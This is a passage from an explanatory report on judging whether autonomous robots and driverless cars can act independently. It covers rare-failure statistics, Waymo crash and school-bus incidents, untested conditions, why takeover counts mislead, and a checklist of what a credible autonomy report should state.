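Clustered failures can also make long runs of success more likely. Suppose a robot succeeds 99.8% of the time on nine days in ten, and 85% of the time on the tenth because of glare from a window. Its average is still 98.3%, but it completes 40 tasks without a failure on 83% of days, compared with 51% if its success rate were 98.3% every day. Readers can't tell from the average alone whether a robot's failures are concentrated on a few bad days or spread evenly across days.

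### Why rare accidents defeat ordinary testing

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. People in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, its developer would need

$$\frac{3}{1.09\times 10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years. Showing that the cars are modestly better than people, instead of merely no worse, would take billions of miles.

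Larger fleets have since shortened the wait, and less severe crashes provide evidence sooner because they are more common. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving and found that the driverless cars had far fewer crashes that caused injury. That distance is about a fifth of what Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to compare death rates. The cars' software also changed during those miles, so adding them up assumes that each new version was at least as safe as the last.

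A self-driving car can have a good overall crash record and still have a specific fault. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year. The NTSB investigated further incidents on January 12 and 14. These reports are consistent with the injury figures, because a car can pass a bus illegally many times without hitting a child, and so crash rates alone would not have revealed the problem.

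### Conditions that nobody thought to test

More miles and more trials make an estimate more precise for the conditions they sample. They can't supply information about conditions they leave out. Suppose that an agent succeeds with probability q in the tested conditions, and that a share u of the situations it meets in use are of kinds the test never included. If the tested kinds occur in the same proportions as before, its overall success rate S satisfies

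$$(1-u)\,q\;\le\;S\;\le\;(1-u)\,q+u.$$

If the agent's success rate in the tested conditions is q = 0.983, and a share u = 0.05 of the situations it meets in use are of untested kinds, its overall success rate S could be anywhere from 93.4% to 98.4%. A million more trials in the tested conditions would estimate q more precisely but would not narrow this range. The test also can't estimate u, because nobody can count the kinds of situation that nobody has thought of.

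This limit applies to the altered benchmarks too. RageVLA learned from demonstrations with objects in random places, so moving an object didn't create an unforeseen condition. Singh and Kanjilal didn't vary the objects' colour or texture, so the training didn't cover changes in appearance. When the objects' appearance changed in the longest tasks, RageVLA succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 92% for π0.5.

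One of three common replies to this problem is to test more widely and to search deliberately for failures instead of sampling at random. A search can find failures in an afternoon that random trials would take years to encounter, and each one proves that the system can fail. But finding nothing proves little unless the search was good, and a success rate on deliberately hard cases doesn't predict the rate in ordinary use. Published tests also become less informative as developers prepare for them. LIBERO-Pro2.0 provides 39,390 training runs that include the kinds of change it tests, so future high scores may show only that a policy has practised them. Having evaluators invent their own tasks, as in RoboArena, is a better safeguard against this.

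Another approach is to put the agent to work gradually, starting with a few machines in easy places under close supervision. The agent then meets real conditions, including those no designer imagined. Of the three approaches, only this one can reveal entirely unexpected problems, but it works only if someone notices them and the early problems do little harm. NHTSA learned from a media report, not from the manufacturer's own reports, that a Waymo car had passed a school bus in Atlanta. Success in easy places is also weak evidence of success at the next stage, which is harder by design.

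Developers can also limit where the agent may operate, for instance to dry roads or to boxes under 5 kilograms. This makes u smaller without improving the agent, but I would not count that against the method, because a true narrow claim is more useful than a broad one nobody can check. But the agent must recognise when it has reached a limit and have something safe to do there. Several car companies told Markey's office that a car that loses contact with its helpers will usually pull over. His office points out that this assumes the car can pull over safely without advice.

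Remote help has the same weakness, because a car that doesn't detect a problem won't request help. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) explains that Waymo's staff respond when a car requests help, and describes a shooting in Austin as exposing the limits of such supervision.

Together, these measures can provide strong support for letting an agent act on its own under stated conditions, with monitoring to catch problems the tests missed. They can't show that it will behave well in every unforeseen situation, however many trials are run.

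### Why takeover counts are hard to compare

How often people step in depends on the supervisor as well as the agent, so counting interventions can mislead, even though it seems simpler and covers whatever conditions arise in real use. Suppose a robot meets 1,000 difficult moments and would fail in 20 of them without help. A cautious supervisor takes over 60 times and prevents 18 failures, while a relaxed one takes over 12 times and prevents 12. The same robot looks five times as independent under the relaxed supervisor, although it fails eight times instead of two.

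Companies also disagree about what to count. In the Austin school-bus incident, one wrong word from a remote agent sent the car past the bus, but the agent never touched the controls, so by a strict definition no takeover occurred. If a Tesla employee had driven the car past the bus at 5 miles per hour, that would have counted as a takeover under the same definition.

Results also depend on whether interventions are counted by the hour or by the mile. A car that needs help once an hour needs it every 60 miles on a fast motorway and every 15 miles in a slow city, so counting by the mile makes it look four times as good on the motorway. A company can also improve its figures by choosing easier routes. Interventions may each count once regardless of length, whether they are two-second corrections or ten-minute rescues.

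Takeover counts are still useful for tracking one system over time if the definition of a takeover, the routes and the supervisors' instructions stay the same. Comparisons between systems need to report takeovers alongside the failures that nobody prevented. Where a failure would do little harm, a more direct method is to pick some attempts at random and forbid help during them, so that their success rate doesn't depend on how cautious the supervisor is.

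### What a credible report should state

A report that an agent acts independently should give enough detail for a reader to work out what the agent did and what people did. It should state:

- **The claim.** Which jobs the agent did alone, and which ones people kept, including resets, monitoring and judging success.
- **Human help during the test.** Every takeover, answer to a question and remote command, with how long each lasted and who decided that it was necessary.
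- **The state of the policy.** Whether the weights were frozen, and if not, what changed them and whether anyone approved the updates.
- **All attempts.** How many the agent made, how many the researchers discarded and why, and whether they fixed these rules before the test.
- **Starting conditions.** Who chose the positions, objects, routes or tasks, and by what method.
- **The instruction and observations.** Exactly what the agent received, and anything that its helpers could see but it couldn't.
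- **Comparisons.** Results without guidance, with a frozen policy and with ordinary practice, from the same starting agents and with the same amount of training.
- **Counts and intervals.** Successes and trials for each condition, not only an average, with the number of separate robots, scenes, trainers and training runs.
- **Altered conditions.** What the testers changed, whether the agent had trained on similar changes, and how they checked that the altered task was possible.
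- **Failures.** What went wrong, how much harm it did, whether the failures came in clusters, and whether the agent noticed.
- **Operating limits.** Where the claim applies, how the agent detects that it has left those conditions, and what it does then.
- **The testers.** Who ran the trials, who paid for them, and whether outsiders can repeat them.
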